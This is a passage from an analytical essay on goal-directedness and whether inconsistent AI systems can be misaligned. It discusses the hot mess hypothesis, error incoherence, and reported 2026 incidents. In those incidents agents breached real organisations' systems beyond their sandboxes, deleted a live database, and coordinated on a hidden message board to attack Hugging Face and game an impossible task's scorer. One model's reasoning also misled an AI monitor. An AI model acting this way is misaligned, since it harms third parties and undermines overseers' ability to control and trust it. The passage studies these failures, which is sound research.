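Rajcic and Søgaard think that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, not whether the system really has a goal. They argue that looking inside the system does not avoid this problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, and a goal may depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may be directed at cheese without representing cheese.

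To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because a different program might have succeeded, and Beckmann and colleagues identified a taxi's target direction from a network's activations rather than its weights.

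Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera's measure compares two ways of producing a policy. One picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does well by it, and the other picks the policy itself at random. The policy's goal-directedness is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

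A policy that is four times as likely under the first method scores 4. In small simulated worlds, policies with high scores tended to avoid standing still and to keep more options open. But Xu and Rivera adopt Dennett's approach, on which no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, so their measure does not depend on the claim that Rajcic and Søgaard reject.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to this kind of criticism that a formal measure makes its interpretation explicit, because it measures goal-directedness relative to a particular candidate goal. This is reasonable, since speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people can still measure it objectively once they agree on one. But someone has to choose which candidate goals to test. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful as long as researchers make their assumptions clear.

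For an inconsistent system, the result also depends on which beliefs the observer assumes. Suppose the courier takes each route on half its trips. If an observer assumes the courier always has credence 0.7 that the bridge is open, the goal of fast delivery predicts its choices no better than chance, and the observer may conclude that the courier has no such goal. If the observer knows which belief the planner uses each morning, the same goal predicts every choice.

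Arghal and colleagues try to deal with this by judging a model's choices against its own representation of its surroundings as well as against the truth. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids of various sizes. The model did worse in larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid did not affect its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up on 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

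From these moves alone, it is hard to tell whether the model had the key as a goal or a mistaken belief about what the key was for. The researchers therefore decoded the model's activations and found a map with approximate positions for the model and its goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. So a wrong turn could be a sensible move given an inaccurate map, rather than a sign that the model had stopped pursuing the goal. However, the researchers had assigned the goal, so they knew which square to look for on the map.

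## Whether an inconsistent system can be misaligned

When an AI agent does harm, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have been confused. One sceptical argument concludes that inconsistent systems can only be confused. It has three premises:

1. A system is misaligned only if it has a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend.
2. A system has a goal only if its beliefs are consistent.
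3. The beliefs of current AI systems are inconsistent.

If all three premises are true, current systems cannot be misaligned, and any harm they do is accidental. None of them holds up in this form, but weaker versions raise questions about how AI systems will fail.

### Testing the premises

The first premise covers only part of what people mean by misalignment. Suppose customers want their parcels quickly and in one piece, but the courier cares only about speed, so it throws parcels over the garden gate to save a minute. Its goal is misaligned. Now suppose another courier wants what the customers want but believes that parcels never break. It throws them too, so its behaviour is misaligned even though its goal is not. If we tell both couriers that parcels break, only the second will stop.

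The second premise fails because the courier that cares only about speed can also contradict itself about the bridge. Throwing the parcel saves a minute on either route, so the courier throws it whichever belief its planner uses. A weaker and more plausible premise is that a system has no goal if it is so confused that no goal helps to explain what it does. But counting a system's contradictions cannot show that it is this confused, because many of them may not affect its actions.

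The third premise is true of many models' answers across separate conversations, but much less true within one conversation. If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein suggests, that agent may be consistent enough to satisfy even the second premise. It can also last long enough to do harm, since some agents now work on one task for more than a day. So we need to ask whether the misalignment belongs to a model, one run of it, or a group of agents working together.

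### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein rejects the first premise. He calls an AI system misaligned if it pursues either the wrong goal or no consistent goal at all. He expects the second problem to be more common and compares its dangers to those of industrial accidents.

Sohl-Dickstein questions a familiar story about catastrophe, in which people build a machine much smarter than themselves, give it a slightly wrong goal, and lose control when it seizes power to achieve that goal. The story assumes that the machine will organise everything it does around one goal. He doubts this because people are apparently the smartest animals, yet their goals change and they often sabotage themselves. Pursuing a single goal also strongly constrains a system's behaviour, and he expects that constraint to become harder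 to satisfy as systems become more complex. He therefore proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

To test this, he recruited 14 scientists. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

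Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They were asked to consider both whether a single utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermined itself. Someone with many unrelated interests would rate poorly on the first criterion but not necessarily on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because we understand fewer of its actions.

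Even if systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, they may still become more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. For example, if total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability rises from 8 to 40.

### Do models fail in the same way each time?

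Sohl-Dickstein later joined Hägele and colleagues in testing the idea on AI systems. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should make the same errors repeatedly, while a hot mess should make different ones. To get the error incoherence for a whole set of questions *q_i*, they added up the variance and the error before dividing:

$$\text{Error incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

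Suppose a model passes a pass-or-fail test with probability *p*, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so its error incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is *p*. If we pick one of the model's failures at random from a set of such tests, error incoherence is therefore the chance that the model would pass that test on a new attempt.

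Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly measured error using the probabilities that models gave to each answer, but squared error produced similar results.

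Their clearest finding was that, on every task, errors varied more between attempts when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed the same or fell as model size increased, though this trend was noisy.

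In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned what to aim at faster than they learned to reach it reliably. They conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal.

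### Criticisms of the measure

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs can have an error incoherence close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researchers now use the term "error incoherence".

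The author's reply distinguishes consistency between attempts from consistency within one attempt, which the paper did not study. This distinction matters for misalignment. Suppose a courier steals 5% of the parcels it carries, chosen at random to avoid a noticeable pattern. Each parcel has a 95% chance of arriving, so the courier's error incoherence is 0.95, but all the thefts serve one goal. A commenter makes the same point about games, where the best strategy is often to choose moves at random. Similarly, an agent might pick a goal at random each morning and pursue it competently all day.

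Another commenter, who defends the paper, thinks such an agent would be unstable, because if it forgets today's goal by tomorrow it will keep changing direction and achieve little. This is a good objection if the agent has no records, but an agent can keep its goal in a conversation or a shared file. The same commenter argues that random failures are evidence against AI systems becoming generally competent before training has settled what they aim at. If that happened, their failures should be consistent, like those of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of towards a coin. The commenter calls this evidence extremely weak, which seems right, partly because a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would not show its real goal in these experiments.

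Difficulty may also still explain some of the link between longer reasoning and variable errors. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the differences between questions, but the attempts can differ in other ways. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. A model might also reason for longer when it is already undecided, in which case longer reasoning would accompany variable errors without causing them. Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the pattern.

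The finding is not trivial, however. Contrary to one commenter's suggestion, making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't have to raise the share of error due to variance. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, its mistakes add only to bias.

The paper itself identifies a more serious limitation. It divides bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

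The gap between a model's average behaviour and what its developers intended has two parts. The first is the gap between that behaviour and what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues think the second gap was negligible in their tests, which had clear right answers. They worry that it will come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their results therefore give little reassurance about systems that learned from flawed rewards.

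### Agents that treated the internet as a simulation

Several AI agents broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to find a secret on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

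In July, Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. This was close to the sceptic's conclusion. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs, and judged their behaviour misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to avoid oversight.

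The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Separate copies of the model, which Anthropic showed the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so during the task.

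If the model acted only because of a false belief, this would be an accident. To test whether the belief drove its actions, the researchers replayed the run from certain points with altered evidence. At one point, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its planned route only when told unambiguously that it was dealing with the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

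We can use expected utility to see what this implies. Suppose that an agent values solving the exercise at 1, harming a real organisation at −*h*, and stopping at 0. If it has credence *p* that its target is real, it should continue only if

$$(1-p) > p\,h$$

In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. At 5%, continuing makes sense only if *h* is less than 19. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite the risk, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new evidence. At 2%, the limit rises to 49, so the lower estimate made continuing easier to justify.

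The other two cases that Anthropic studied in depth differ from this one. The last column of this table is an inference from the replays:

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it in replays | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | An unambiguous statement that it was real | Biased beliefs and too little concern about harm |
| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet | Inserting a statement that it was real into the model's reasoning | Mainly biased beliefs |
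| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was real but part of the exercise | A clear statement that the model had no permission | An unchecked belief about permission |

These diagnoses are uncertain. Using tools that examine the network, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 registered its surroundings as real in 19% of the actions where it explicitly called them simulated, but such tools can give false descriptions. Anthropic also reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

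The internal research model's false belief may have come from its pursuit of the task. Its original target had shut down, so the model could not complete its task. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown. A drive to finish the task therefore seems to have contributed to the confusion that sceptics cite as a reason to doubt that a system has a misaligned goal.

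The incidents also show that error incoherence is a poor guide to behaviour within a single run. Mythos 5 pursued the same plan for more than a thousand actions, so it acted coherently within that run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. If we count those nine runs as failures of a single test, the error incoherence is 34/43, or 0.79. By this measure the failures were mostly random, but all nine runs affected real people or organisations.

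### Running a command it would advise against

Some failures need no elaborate reasoning. Users of coding agents have told stories of an agent deleting a company's live database. If asked in a new conversation, the same model might correctly say that the command deletes the database and advise against running it, yet still run it while working on a task.

This resembles Egan's example of someone who tries to check their email during a power cut. In both cases, the knowledge is available for answering a question but doesn't affect the action. We have no reason to think the model has a goal of deleting databases, but its behaviour is clearly misaligned with what the user intended.

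We could investigate by asking the model about the command just before the model runs it. If the model then stops, the main fault was a failure to use information it already had. If it admits that the command is harmful and runs it anyway, or makes up a reason why this database doesn't matter, the case is more like that of Mythos 5.

Anthropic tried something similar by reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before a harmful action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. So knowledge that a model has just used can lose its influence within a few steps.

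Calling the deletion an accident does not make it less serious. A much more powerful system that failed to use information it had could do enormous damage by accident.

### A goal shared by a group

A goal can also outlast any single agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a security test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

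Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their records to check how they had solved the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that this was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. Their false belief helps explain why they chose this target, but not why they were trying to cheat.

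The group coordinated imperfectly. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. But the message board preserved the group's aims when individual runs ended, and new agents quickly adopted them. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part in it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A developer who tested each agent alone could have missed the shared goal, because it depended on what the agents read on the board.

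### Predicting, testing and correcting failures

These explanations lead to different predictions and remedies:

| Source of the failure | What we should expect | Useful test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Different errors on each attempt | Repeat the same task many times | Combine several attempts |
| Knowledge the system does not use | Errors in some contexts but not others | Ask about the action just before it happens | Bring the knowledge into the decision |
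| A harmful goal | Actions that serve the same target when beliefs change | Change the evidence and see what the system does | Change what training rewards |

Real failures can have more than one source, as the case of Mythos 5 suggests, and each source needs a different remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. If a model chooses a harmful action in 30% of independent attempts, following the majority of 11 attempts lowers that rate to about 8%. But if the rate starts at 70%, the same method raises it to about 92%. Averaging is also impractical for many real actions, such as deleting a database, because the first attempt may be irreversible.

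Rare failures can become almost certain over enough runs. The UK AI Security Institute observed unsanctioned actions at a rate of 9 in 43 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such failure.

Testing is harder when a system's account of its beliefs is unreliable. Anthropic had an AI monitor review the incident involving Mythos 5. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half after the researchers removed the reasoning.

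Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent systems to be less likely to take people by surprise, because their faults would be obvious at every stage of development. The incidents count against this, since Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the problem was. This was partly because no test had included both mixed evidence about whether the surroundings were real and an exercise with no permitted solution.

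Anthropic later built simulated exercises of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever the models took such actions, they had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. These tests therefore cannot fully distinguish models that act harmfully only in obvious simulations from models that would convince themselves that a real system was simulated.

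Changing a model's training may correct its beliefs as well as its priorities. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with another version trained more on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, success is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The other version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This fits the idea that an excessive drive to finish tasks contributes to false beliefs, although the training could have improved the model's reasoning in other ways.

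### Does consistency make a system safer?

Making a system more consistent can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on its goal and on which belief survives. Suppose the courier wants to steal parcels and sell them to a buyer across the bridge, but tries only when its credence that the bridge is open is at least 0.6. If it uses its credences of 0.7 and 0.5 equally often, it steals on half of all mornings. If an engineer removes the contradiction, the courier will steal every morning if the engineer keeps the 0.7 credence and never if the engineer keeps the 0.5.

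The internal research model's behavior also depended on which of its conflicting beliefs it kept. It stopped its attack in every replay where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, and in none where the inserted statement was that they were simulated. Either statement could have settled the conflict in the evidence, but only the true one, that the surroundings were real, prevented harm.

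A system can also become more consistent by ignoring evidence. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By its 250th action, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. For much of the run, its stated view of its surroundings became more consistent while remaining false.

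Accurate beliefs are a better aim than consistency alone, but they help a system pursue harmful goals as well as good ones. Sohl-Dickstein therefore suggests that if AI systems start becoming more coherent as they become more intelligent, we should treat that as a warning sign. Grace argues that inconsistent agents have reasons to reform themselves, which implies that systems could become more coherent without anyone planning it.

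An engineer who suspects the courier of theft should therefore investigate its goal before repairing its beliefs. The engineer should check the goal again afterwards, because a corrected belief can change what the goal refers to. However, a confused courier's behaviour is poor evidence about its goal. One solution is to correct its beliefs in a closed test area and observe what it does with an accurate map before it carries any real parcels.
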